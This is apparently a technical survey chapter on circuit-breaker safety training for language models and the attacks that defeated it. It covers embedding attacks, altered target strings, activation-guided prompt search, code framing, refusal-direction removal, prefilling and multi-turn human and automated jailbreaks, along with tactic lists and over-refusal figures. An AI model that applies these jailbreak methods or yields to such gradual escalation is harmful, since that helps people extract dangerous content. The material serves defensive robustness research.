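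## Circuit breakers and the first attacks that broke them (June and July 2024)

R2D2 learned to resist one kind of attack prompt but remained vulnerable to others. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (June 2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed training on harmful answers instead of attack prompts. Their method disrupts a model's internal states when it starts to write something harmful, so that the rest of the answer is a refusal or nonsense. Andy Zou had led the work on the GCG attack, and Maksym Andriushchenko, another author, had led the work on the random search attack that broke R2D2.

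The circuit breakers team reported low attack success rates, even against attackers who could manipulate the model's internals. In July 2024, two other groups tested the published models with modified attacks. Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler raised the success rate of an embedding attack from about 10% to 100%, and the research group Confirm Labs found a working text prompt by changing the attack's target string.

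### How the training works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers, called a representation, which carries information about what the model is reading or writing. Circuit breakers are a family of methods that act on these representations. Nearly all later studies tested one of these methods, representation rerouting. A rerouted model is one trained with this method.

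The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains short harmful requests and answers in many categories. The team generated these with an uncensored language model, then removed any that closely resembled a HarmBench request. The retain set contains text on which the model should not change. It consists of ordinary conversations and XSTest prompts, which test for exaggerated refusals.

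Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so a harmful request tends to put it in a refusing state rather than the harmful state that the training has to reach. The team therefore included harmful answers with the requests removed in its training data. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would not weaken its existing refusals.

Let $\text{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x)$ be the representation of a text $x$ in the original model, which stays frozen, and $\text{rep}_{cb}(x)$ its representation in the model under training. For a text $x_s$ from the circuit breaker set and a text $x_r$ from the retain set, the two losses are

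$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{cos}(\text{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_s), \text{rep}_{cb}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\|\text{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_r) - \text{rep}_{cb}(x_r)\big\|_2.$$

At step $t$ of $T$, training minimizes their weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \mathcal{L}_s + c_r \mathcal{L}_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. If the original model's representation were the two-number vector $(1, 0)$, a new representation of $(0.6, 0.8)$ would have a loss of 0.6, while $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ would both have a loss of zero. The rerouting loss therefore pushes the representation away from its old direction without specifying a new one, which helps explain why rerouted models often produce gibberish.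 Zou and colleagues did not steer the model towards a refusal, which they left to future work. They tried random target directions, but several versions failed to train, and the cosine loss was the most stable.

The weight $\alpha$ was 5 for Mistral-7B and 10 for Llama-3-8B. Training began with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ended with the two losses weighted equally. The team applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small matrices added to layers 0 to 20. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one A100 processor, whereas R2D2 had taken 16 hours on eight.

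### Why it should work against any attack

Attack prompts vary endlessly, but according to Zou and colleagues, the representation that produces a harmful output does not depend on the attack used. A defense that acts on this representation would then be "attack-agnostic", and developers would only have to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs. The model also generates an answer in many steps, and the attacker has to keep control through all of them, so each step gives the defense another chance to stop the output.

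The argument has two weak points. The first is that the training set must cover the harmful outputs that matter. The team tested this by splitting its data into six categories of harm and training a separate model on each. Every model resisted requests in its own category well, but its resistance to requests in another category depended on how similar the two categories were. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Rerouting therefore still needs examples of harmful answers, though not of attacks.

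The other weak point is the assumption that a harmful answer always passes through internal states like those seen in training. The loss applies only to the training texts, so an unusual input might produce harmful text through different states. Only experiments can show whether such inputs exist and how easily attackers can find them.

Zou and colleagues confirmed on examples that the mechanism works as intended. When they prefilled Llama-3 with the start of a harmful answer, the representations of the original and rerouted models diverged sharply from layer 10 onward, before the model had generated any text itself. In another example, the divergence began only after the model had started generating.

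### The original results

The team tested the models on HarmBench requests, scored the responses with HarmBench's judge, and checked the verdicts by hand. Three attacks required more than chat access: prefilling, an embedding attack, and a representation attack. The representation attack added a direction to the model's internal states that made harmful output more likely. The table gives the ASR in percent.

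| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Rerouted Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Rerouted Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Representation | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

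R2D2 did better than rerouted Mistral only against GCG, which it had trained on, and against requests translated into other languages. Rerouting had little effect on general ability. Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00. Another model, Cygnet, combined rerouting with other ways of controlling representations. Its ASR was 0.0% in nine of the ten settings and 7.9% under the embedding attack.

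Rerouting also protected a model that takes images as well as text, lowering the attack success rate of optimized images from 91.0% to 14.3%. In a test of AI agents, the attacker forced the model to begin its answer with the name of a function to call, much as in prefilling. Rerouting lowered the share of harmful requests the model carried out from 82% to 14%.

These tests were far more varied than those most defenses had faced, and several of the attacks were new to the model. But Zou and colleagues had tuned the training on static attacks from HarmBench, and most of the attacks in the table were standard ones, not adapted to rerouting. GCG and the embedding attack, for example, optimized for a compliant opening, as they would have against any model.

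### The embedding attack and its re-evaluation

A language model begins by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in the prompt. In an embedding attack, the attacker skips the lookup for part of the input and supplies vectors directly. If $E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for a request $x$, $A$ a matrix of $S$ added vectors and $t^\star$ the target string, the attacker solves

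$$\min_{A} \; \mathcal{L}(A) = -\log p\big(t^\star \mid E(x) \oplus A\big),$$

where $\oplus$ means that $A$ comes after the request. The objective is the same as in GCG, but the search is much easier. GCG has to swap whole tokens, whereas the numbers in $A$ can change by any amount, like the pixels of an image. They need not match any real token, so the attacker usually can't type the result into a chat window.

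Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack that Zou and colleagues had used:

1. They replaced ordinary gradient descent with signed gradient steps, $A \leftarrow A - \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_A \mathcal{L})$. The original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate $\eta$. Taking only the sign makes every step the same size, however large or small the gradient is.
2. They started the search from the embeddings of a meaningful piece of text.
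3. They generated up to 20 answers for each request.

| Embedding attack | Rerouted Mistral-7B | Rerouted Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Signed steps and meaningful start | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with up to 20 generations | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the clearest evidence that the original test was too weak. Those two changes required no extra computation, and Schwinn and Geisler did not tune the attack's settings, yet the ASR rose almost fourfold on Mistral and more than fivefold on Llama-3. Defensive distillation had failed similarly eight years earlier, when Carlini and Wagner corrected the scale of the numbers in a standard attack.

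The third change is different because it alters what counts as success. With one answer per request, the ASR is the share of requests for which a single answer is harmful. With 20, it is the share for which at least one answer is. If every answer had the same independent chance $p$ of being harmful, the rate over 20 answers would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{20}.$$

For the original 9.6%, this gives 87% with no improvement in the attack. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the formula's figure is too high, but it shows why 100% and 9.6% are not directly comparable. An attacker who can recognize a good answer needs only one, so counting the best of 20 is reasonable for a worst-case test as long as the original attack is scored the same way.

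As with the repeated tries on Claude models, more answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. This matters especially for rerouted models because they may open with a compliant phrase and then produce gibberish.

A later experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) ran an embedding attack on 41 HarmBench requests with six settings and kept the most harmful result for each request. On rerouted Llama-3, the attack success rate was 90.24% according to HarmBench's judge but 29.27% according to StrongREJECT, a judge that grades how harmful an answer is. On the original Llama-3, the rates were 100% with HarmBench's judge and 90.24% with StrongREJECT, so strictness alone does not explain StrongREJECT's low rate on the rerouted model.

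The choice of settings also mattered. According to HarmBench's judge, individual settings succeeded on 27% to 54% of requests, compared with 90% when the best of six was taken for each request. Simko and colleagues used a variant of the original attack, so their results can't be used to correct Schwinn and Geisler's numbers. But they suggest that the 100% overstates how often the attacker would get a coherent harmful answer, and that the original 9.6% was still much too low.

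### What an unconstrained embedding attack can show

Zou and colleagues had themselves called the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model". An attacker normally needs a model's weights to feed vectors into it, so the attack's success is weak evidence of what a customer could do through a chat window.

An attack that can choose any input vectors is useful as a check on the evaluation. Athalye and colleagues warned that an attack without limits on an image classifier should succeed 100% of the time, and that a lower rate suggests a weak attack. By the same reasoning, the 9.6% success rate on Llama-3 should have raised doubts about the attack before anyone credited the defense. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker needs a whole coherent answer from a language model, not just a wrong label, so a model that had lost the relevant knowledge could resist even this attack.

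That possibility makes the result important for circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had described their method as removing models' "ability to produce harmful outputs". If an unusual input can bring the harmful answers back, the ability is still in the weights, and the training has only made it harder to reach. Embedding attacks don't measure how much harder it is to reach for an attacker restricted to real text.

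### A different target string

Ben Thompson and Michael Sklar of Confirm Labs tested attacks made of real text. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, published a few days after the models became available, they argue that the attacks in the original evaluation all tried to force a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is". This is true of GCG and the embedding attack, but not of the whole evaluation, which also included prompts written by people and machine-translated requests.

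They replaced the usual target string with the first item of a plausible numbered answer, and GCG-style optimization then succeeded. This was the fourth target they had tried, and they called the model "moderately vulnerable" to such changes. In *FLRT* (2024), a paper on their own attack, Thompson and Sklar explain why the choice of target matters so much. When asked for one harmful guide, the ordinary Llama-3-8B had a probability of about 4 in a million of starting its answer with "Here" and about 8 in a quadrillion of starting with "Sure". A search for a prompt that makes the model say "Sure" therefore starts at a much greater disadvantage.

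Readers objected that Confirm Labs had chosen the target string on a single request and then tested it on the same one, which shows that a successful prompt exists but not how often the approach works. One critic added that a person or a second model has to write a suitable opening for each request, and that developers could easily train against such openings. This critic cared most about the attacker's effort, and would consider it a strong result for the defense if rerouting meant that GCG needed four times as many runs for each success and a hand-picked target every time.

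Another reader replied that a single case is informative when the claim is about the worst case. Confirm Labs doubted that training against such openings would be easy, because they had seen no model come close to resisting the full range. The reader was right about worst-case claims, but a single case can't be used to measure the added effort that concerned the critic.

*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025) tests a changed objective more broadly. Its attack, IRIS, searches for prompts that also switch off the model's safety feature. IRIS succeeded against circuit breakers 25% of the time, compared with 2.5% for GCG. This supports the claim that GCG's low rate came partly from its objective, though three out of four IRIS attempts still failed.

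### An attack guided by internal activations

Confirm Labs' other attack did not use a fixed target string for most of the answer. Thompson and Sklar found that a standard search often produced prompts containing part of the target string, which the model copied before refusing. They instead searched for prompts that made the model imitate a version of itself that complies.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 2,500 harmful examples so that it stops refusing. Change only the first few layers.
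2. Give the copy the plain request and let it write the beginning of an answer, $t_1, \dots, t_K$.
3. Search for a prompt that makes the unmodified model's internal activations resemble those of the copy while it processes the same answer.

If $R$ is the request, $P$ the attack prompt that contains it and $h$ the activations at a chosen layer, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big\| h_{\text{model}}(P, t_{<i}) - h_{\text{copy}}(R, t_{<i}) \big\|^2.$$

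The full objective also forces the first few tokens and penalizes improbable or repetitive prompts, so that the result reads more like ordinary prose. The search needs the model's weights, but the attack it produces is plain text. The paper uses layer 20, which is also one of the two layers where Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss. Rerouting pushes harmful activations away from their old values, while this attack searches directly for a prompt that produces the activations of a compliant model.

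*Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that FLRT broke the rerouted model easily, even though the prompt had to be fluent. The FLRT paper adds only that the defense did not hold up in initial experiments. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025), which compares several defenses with a new one, later reported success rates. FLRT had an attack success rate of 80.96% on rerouted Llama-3, against 94.61% on the original model, and 94.42% on a version of Llama-2 that the researchers rerouted themselves with the published code. GCG's rates on the same two rerouted models were 1.73% and 0.58%, so testing with GCG alone would have made them look almost unbreakable.

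### Later tests without a stronger optimizer

FLRT still requires a compute-intensive search with full access to the weights. A simpler attack, CodeAttack, presents the harmful request as a programming task. It had an ASR of 45.19% on rerouted Llama-3 in *Bleeding Pathways* and 45.7% in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), about half the rate on the original model in each case. This is stronger evidence against the attack-agnostic argument than the embedding result, because a user can send such prompts through an ordinary chat window. The attack probably still worked because the harmful conversations in the training set looked too different from answers written as code.

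Xie and colleagues also tried a variation of the representation attack. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's representations, called the refusal direction, is strongly associated with refusing, and an attacker with the weights can delete it. When Xie and colleagues deleted this direction from rerouted Llama-3, the attack succeeded 1.2% of the time if they had computed the direction on the rerouted model itself, and 48.0% of the time if they had computed it on the original Llama-3.

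The transferred attack, which used a refusal direction from the original model, did far better than the direct attack, which used one from the rerouted model. Similarly, in image classifiers with masked gradients, adversarial examples from a substitute model beat a direct attack. Rerouting seems to have made the direction harder to find while leaving much of the old refusal mechanism in use. The result was reversed on rerouted Llama-2, where the direct attack succeeded 66.0% of the time and the transferred one only 7.9%.

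*SoK* (2026), a survey that compares jailbreak defenses, finds that circuit breakers do considerably lower the ASR of most attacks, though not to zero, and add almost no overhead at run time. In August 2024, people who attacked the same models over several turns of conversation succeeded much more often than the automated attacks of the time. In October 2025, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning reached an ASR of 100%.

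### More refusals of harmless prompts

A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. Zou and colleagues checked for this with 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Rerouting raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%, well below Claude 3 Opus's 20.6%. Confirm Labs found a larger increase, from 4% to 38.5%, on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound potentially harmful.

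The two results are compatible. Confirm Labs later ran both tests and found that Claude 3 Opus refused 20% of a WildChat sample but only 9% of the OR-Bench prompts. Many of its WildChat refusals had nothing to do with danger. For instance, it declined to write about copyrighted characters, or it asked for clarification and the judge counted this as a refusal. OR-Bench concentrates on prompts near the line between harmful and harmless, where rerouting had changed the circuit-breaker model most.

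The rerouted model seemed to react to certain words. For example, it refused to help a person with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". Keywords can't be the whole explanation, since it also refused harmful requests in French and harmful requests with no suspicious words. One reader thought it acceptable for a model to refuse prompts with odd mentions of illegal activity. But if rerouting lowered the model's threshold for refusing, part of its lower ASR came from general caution, and a fair comparison would use an undefended model tuned to refuse equally often.

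### Prefilling against rerouted models

Prefilling had broken almost every model Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on, but it was one of the weakest attacks on rerouted models. In the original test, the prefilled text was one generic sentence agreeing to help and restating the request, followed by a colon and a blank line. The attack succeeded on 3.3% of requests for rerouted Llama-3 and 4.9% for rerouted Mistral, as scored by HarmBench's judge with manual checks.

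Xie and colleagues got similar results in 2025 on four rerouted models, with 500 requests sampled from AdvBench, HarmBench and a third benchmark:

| Model | ASR of prefilling, original model | ASR of prefilling, rerouted model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.1% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5% | 0.2% |

Rerouting should handle prefilling attacks best, because the circuit breaker set consists largely of harmful answers, some of them without the request, and prefilling gives the model the beginning of such an answer. Other training methods can give the same protection. When Xie and colleagues trained the four models on examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, prefilling succeeded between 0.2% and 3.0% of the time. That training did much less against other attacks. GCG still broke the resulting Llama-3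 on 50% of requests, compared with 0% for the rerouted one.

Even short openings can get past some defenses. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the first 5 to 25 tokens of HarmBench's target strings as openings to test a method meant to give a model several independent ways of refusing. The method lowered the average attack success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama-3-8B still complied with 83.5% to 87.5% of requests.

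The wording and length of the opening can greatly affect how well the attack works. Zou and colleagues noted that the actual beginning of a harmful answer can work better than a generic sentence. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tried openings of up to 2,500 tokens, taken from the answers of a deliberately misaligned model. They let each model continue for 50 tokens and searched the continuation for refusal phrases. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests after a 100-token opening. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained to refuse partway through an answer refused 47% to 61% of requests after a 500-token opening, depending on the benchmark.

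Zhang and colleagues did not test a rerouted model, and their refusal-phrase test would have suited one badly because it would count gibberish as a failure to refuse. It is also unclear how a longer opening would affect such a model. A longer opening makes the model more likely to continue with a harmful answer, but it also contains more of the harmful text that triggers rerouting.

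## Human multi-turn jailbreaks against four defenses (August 2024)

The attacks that first broke circuit breakers needed the model's weights, which chat users don't have. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested whether skilled people could break such defenses through conversation alone. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers.

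The study used red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They could take as many turns (a user message and the model's reply) as they liked. They got harmful answers from the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B on 51.7% of requests, and from three other robustness-trained models on 70.4% to 87.9%. Automated attacks on two of the four models had succeeded on at most 10% of requests, even when the results of six attacks were combined.

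### The four defenses

All four defenses start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Li and colleagues left out models trained against a single attack, such as R2D2, which was trained against GCG. The first defense is the rerouted Llama-3 that Zou and colleagues published with their circuit breakers paper.

The second is latent adversarial training (LAT). As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, it follows the same loop as ordinary adversarial training but searches for attacks among the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. In a simplified form, the training solves

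$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, \delta),$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $\delta$ a change to the activations, $\epsilon$ a limit on its size, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that is high when the model with parameters $\theta$ complies. As in an embedding attack, the search is fast because activations are continuous numbers. The hope is that a model trained this way will also resist text prompts that have similar effects on its activations.

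Ordinary refusal training mainly teaches a model to refuse at the start of its answer. The third defense, DeRTa, trains the model to refuse at later points too.

The fourth defense is Cygnet, the model from the circuit breakers paper that only the embedding attack had broken. It is a closed model, and the red teamers accessed it through the company Gray Swan AI.

### How people and programs attacked

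The test set had 240 HarmBench requests: 54 on disinformation, 53 on illegal activities, 52 on cybercrime, 42 on chemical and biological harm, 21 on harassment and 18 on other harm. The red teamers saw only the text of the answers. They could not prefill an answer or edit the model's earlier replies, but they could choose among three temperature settings, which control how random the output is. Each request went through the following procedure:

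1. One red teamer tries for up to 30 minutes and rates the result as a failure, a partial success or a full success.
2. After a partial success, a second red teamer starts from scratch without seeing the first conversation.
3. A reviewer checks each full success against HarmBench's definition of a harmful answer. If the reviewer rejects it, a third red teamer starts from scratch, and a second reviewer checks any full success that results.
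4. GPT-4o judges the conversations that the reviewers approved, and the team discards those it rejects.

As described, the procedure does not include a second attempt at a request if the first person failed completely. At least six people attacked each defense. Most of them had tested pre-release versions of three or more leading language models, but only a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity.

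For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks with HarmBench's default settings, each limited to a single turn. GCG and AutoPrompt use the model's weights, while PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and ZeroShot use only its outputs. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by keeping and recombining the best ones, GPTFuzzer alters jailbreak prompts that people have written, and ZeroShot asks a language model for attack prompts. The team also reported an ensemble rate, which counts a defense as broken on a request if any of the six attacks succeeded. They left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack close to what the red teamers did, because no code for it was available yet.

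### Results on HarmBench

The table gives the ASR in percent. The automated results for Cygnet come from the circuit breakers paper, whose tests may have used a different system prompt.

| Defense | Red teamers | Any of the six automated attacks | PAIR | GCG | AutoPrompt | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | ZeroShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
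| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| DeRTa | 87.9 | 68.3 | 29.6 | 35.0 | 23.8 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 16.2 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | – | – |

On the three open models, human attackers outperformed the ensemble of automated attacks by 43.4 points (circuit breakers), 65.4 points (LAT) and 19.6 points (DeRTa). DeRTa had the smallest gap because the automated attacks had already broken it on more than two thirds of requests.

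The success rates of automated attacks were a poor guide to how well the models would resist human attackers. Circuit breakers and LAT looked almost equally robust against the automated ensemble, but the human success rate was 24 percentage points higher against LAT. Cygnet resisted the automated attacks best, yet people broke it more often than the plain circuit-breaker model.

The Cygnet rate is conservative. On Gray Swan's website, a conversation ends as soon as the model detects harmful content, but the API that the red teamers used lets it continue. Li and colleagues counted only the 169 requests for which the red teamers jailbroke the model before any such detection. Including the 17 for which they succeeded afterwards would raise the rate to 77.5%.

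A successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average against circuit breakers, 12.6 against DeRTa, 17.3 against LAT and 16.5 against Cygnet. These averages leave out failed attempts, so they don't measure how hard each model was to break. The circuit-breaker model, for example, resisted the most requests, even though successful attacks on it were fairly quick.

### Tactics and the red teamers' impressions

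The red teamers labeled each success with one main tactic. Scale AI had developed the list over dozens of commercial projects, and it has seven categories:

- asking for the harmful content directly;
- getting the model to repeat or expand on a harmful statement;
- asking a series of questions that look harmless one by one but add up to a harmful request;
- dictating words or instructions that the answer has to include;
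- hiding the harmful part among harmless text, symbols or synonyms;
- demanding a particular format or style;
- framing the request as, for example, fiction or an emergency.

Direct requests, hidden content and series of harmless-looking requests worked against all four defenses. The success of other tactics depended on the model. One red teamer relied on a certain kind of fictional frame to break Cygnet but found that it almost never worked against LAT.

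In a survey, the red teamers said the circuit-breaker model produced gibberish when certain words came up. A single gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to go back or start again. They said LAT tended to cut its answers short and then refuse any further questions, and they found Cygnet easier to bring back into conversation after a refusal. Several complained that the defenses also blocked harmless questions, and one wrote that as a customer they would not want to use any of these models.

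The team released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset. They removed the models' answers and the conversations that were too sensitive to publish. Replaying these prompts on a new model is a static attack, because the later messages respond to a different model's answers.

The study also tested RMU, a method meant to make a model forget hazardous biology knowledge. Human red teamers recovered the knowledge on 22 of 43 questions, compared with 5 for the best single automated attack and 11 for all six automated attacks combined. The red teamers had no 30-minute limit here, so these counts are not comparable with the HarmBench results.

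### What the comparison can show

The study compares human attackers who had several turns with automated attacks that had one. It had no human attackers limited to one message and no automated attack with several turns, so it can't separate the effect of extra turns from the effect of human skill. Of the successful HarmBench conversations, 91.6% took more than one turn, but nobody checked whether a single well-chosen message would have worked too.

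People also had up to three attempts per request. If every request had received three independent attempts with the same chance of success, the formula used earlier for 20 answers would give a chance per attempt of about 22% for circuit breakers, 37% for LAT and 51% for DeRTa. These rough figures are probably too low, because many requests received only one attempt and some requests were harder than others. Even at these rates, one human attempt per request would have succeeded more often than all six automated attacks combined on circuit breakers and LAT. On DeRTa, the repeated attempts could account for the whole human lead.

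The judging probably favored the automated attacks slightly. GPT-4o first screened the answers from those attacks, and a person then reviewed all 464 that it had labeled harmful. GPT-4o often applied that label to answers that were incomplete, were unrelated to the request or merely repeated text from it. The reviewers also checked 100 answers that it had labeled harmless and found no missed jailbreaks.

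For the human attacks, GPT-4o judged only conversations that reviewers had already approved, so it could only remove successes. It rejected between 5.7% and 11.6% of them, depending on the defense. Judging errors can't explain the gap, because without this filter the human ASR would have been higher, at about 58% on circuit breakers and 85% on LAT.

The automated attacks were weak, which explains part of the gap between human and automated success rates. Li and colleagues ran them with default settings and did not adapt them to the defenses. FLRT, the attack guided by internal activations, later broke the same circuit-breaker model on most of its test requests with a single prompt, though it needed the model's weights. Li and colleagues' study is strong evidence that a model with near-zero attack success rates under standard attacks can still be vulnerable to ordinary chat users. It is much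 weaker evidence that people are better attackers than programs, and the researchers warn against that conclusion.

The human rates are not upper limits either. Someone with a real harmful purpose usually wants the answer to one request, not 240, and can spend much longer than half an hour on it. But human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, so a comparison at equal cost might give quite different results.

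### Why gradual conversations get through

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the model's answer at turn $t$ as

$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad H_{t-1} = \{(q_1, r_1), \dots, (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $q_t$ the user's latest message and $H_{t-1}$ the conversation so far. In single-turn training the history is empty, so the harmful purpose has to appear in $q_1$. In a gradual attack it emerges only from $q_t$ and the history together, and every message may look harmless by itself. Li and colleagues suggest that the defenses failed because developers often train refusals on short, single-turn conversations. This would also explain why DeRTa did badly. A model that can refuse at any point in its answer still has to recognize that the answer is harmful.

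Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for this failure inside the circuit-breaker model. They first trained a small classifier on the model's activations at layer 20, one of the two rerouted layers, to distinguish harmful answers in the circuit breaker set from ordinary ones in the retain set. It correctly classified 99.9% of tokens in held-out examples.

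The team then jailbroke the model by hand in five conversations. They kept each final harmful answer fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns they gave the model. The classifier usually labeled far more of the answer as harmful when the model was given only the last turn than when it was given two. The share labeled harmful tended to fall further as the team added more turns, and it rose in every case when they replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request.

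These results support the earlier doubt that circuit breakers work against every attack. When a conversation escalates gradually, the model's internal states can look ordinary even while it gives a harmful answer, so they do not trigger the defense.

The number of turns may matter less than the text that accumulates over them. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted a whole conversation into one user message, the classifier's results hardly changed, and the model generally still complied. This is not a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's replies. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) merged only the user's messages from the human jailbreak dataset into single prompts, which succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time on several other models. An attack does not always need multiple turns, at least once someone has worked out what to ask.

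The evidence from internal states is still thin because it comes from only five conversations, all using the Crescendo approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that the classifier may have detected some other difference between the training examples and long conversations, such as their format, rather than harmfulness.

If single-turn training is the problem, adding conversations to the training data should help. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) trained circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B with harmful multi-turn examples included. The success rate of ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, fell from 58.5% to 16.5%, and Crescendo's fell from 34% to 10%. But the refusal rate on harmless OR-Bench prompts rose from 8% to 36%.

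Lu and colleagues think these refusals occur because harmless answers on sensitive topics have internal states close to those of harmful answers, so circuit breakers disrupt both. Their own method adds a loss that pushes the two kinds of internal states apart. It gave the same protection against both attacks and kept refusals on OR-Bench at 8%, but refusals on another set of harmless prompts still rose from 14% to 29%. The study did not test circuit breakers trained only on single-turn data, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on multi-turn conversations.

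### Automated attacks with several turns

Language models can now hold such conversations as attackers, and Scale AI has prompted one to act as a red teamer over several turns. It is unclear whether automated attackers limited to chat are as effective as people, because two tests on the circuit-breaker model gave conflicting results.

Bullwinkel and colleagues automated Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and builds each new one on the model's earlier answers. They ran it 20 times on each of ten harmful requests. Each run allowed up to ten turns and up to ten chances to go back after a refusal. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of runs against circuit breakers and 64.2% against the original Llama-3. Human attackers had about the same success against circuit breakers, at 51.7%.

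In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five automated attacks on 159 HarmBench requests and got much lower attack success rates (ASR). The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Attack | How it proceeds | Original Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Builds each question on earlier answers | 61.0 | 18.9 |
| Chain of Attack | Moves step by step closer to the harmful topic | 59.5 | 23.4 |
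| ActorBreaker | Asks about people and things connected with the topic | 23.9 | 14.9 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Inserts smaller requests when the model refuses | 32.9 | 15.0 |
| X-Teaming | Uses several AI agents to plan and revise the conversation | 50.6 | 12.9 |
| Average | | 45.6 | 17.0 |

Crescendo succeeded almost equally often against the original model in both studies, at 64.2% and 61.0%. The studies therefore disagree about how much circuit breakers help, and the choice of requests could explain much of the difference. In the test by Bullwinkel and colleagues, circuit breakers lowered the success rate on one request from 55.6% to 7.1%, but they hardly lowered it on several others, and on one it rose. With only ten requests, a few such cases can change the average a lot. The team must also have left out some runs, because rates such as 7.1% can't result from 20 runs, and they found that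 their automated judge did not always agree with their definition of success. The larger test is the better guide to the average effect, and it suggests that circuit breakers give considerable protection against automated conversations.

The number of interactions allowed and the choice of judge also affect these rates. Zhang and colleagues ran the same five attacks on the original Llama-3-8B, first with up to 50 interactions per request and then with at most 10. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 76.6% to 45.3%, while Crescendo's fell only from 61.0% to 57.9%. When three judges had to agree on each success, Foot-in-the-Door's rate dropped from 93.1% to 25.2%, even with up to 50 interactions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, does not compare published multi-turn rates because the studies differ in their requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules.

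Some automated attacks are stronger than those in the table. Zhang and colleagues built CrescendoX by combining Crescendo's method of writing messages with X-Teaming's method of revising them and deciding when to retry. CrescendoX outperformed both on 19 of 21 models. Gong and colleagues did not include it in their test of circuit breakers.

Most of these attacks rely on a judge model to score the target's replies and guide the next message. Gong and colleagues propose D-Judge, a defense that rewrites each reply so that it keeps its meaning but misleads the attacker's judge. Together with circuit breakers, D-Judge lowered the average ASR of the five attacks to 3.0%. It would probably do less against human red teamers, who read the replies themselves. Its developers expect it to fail against prompts that an attacker has prepared in advance on another model.

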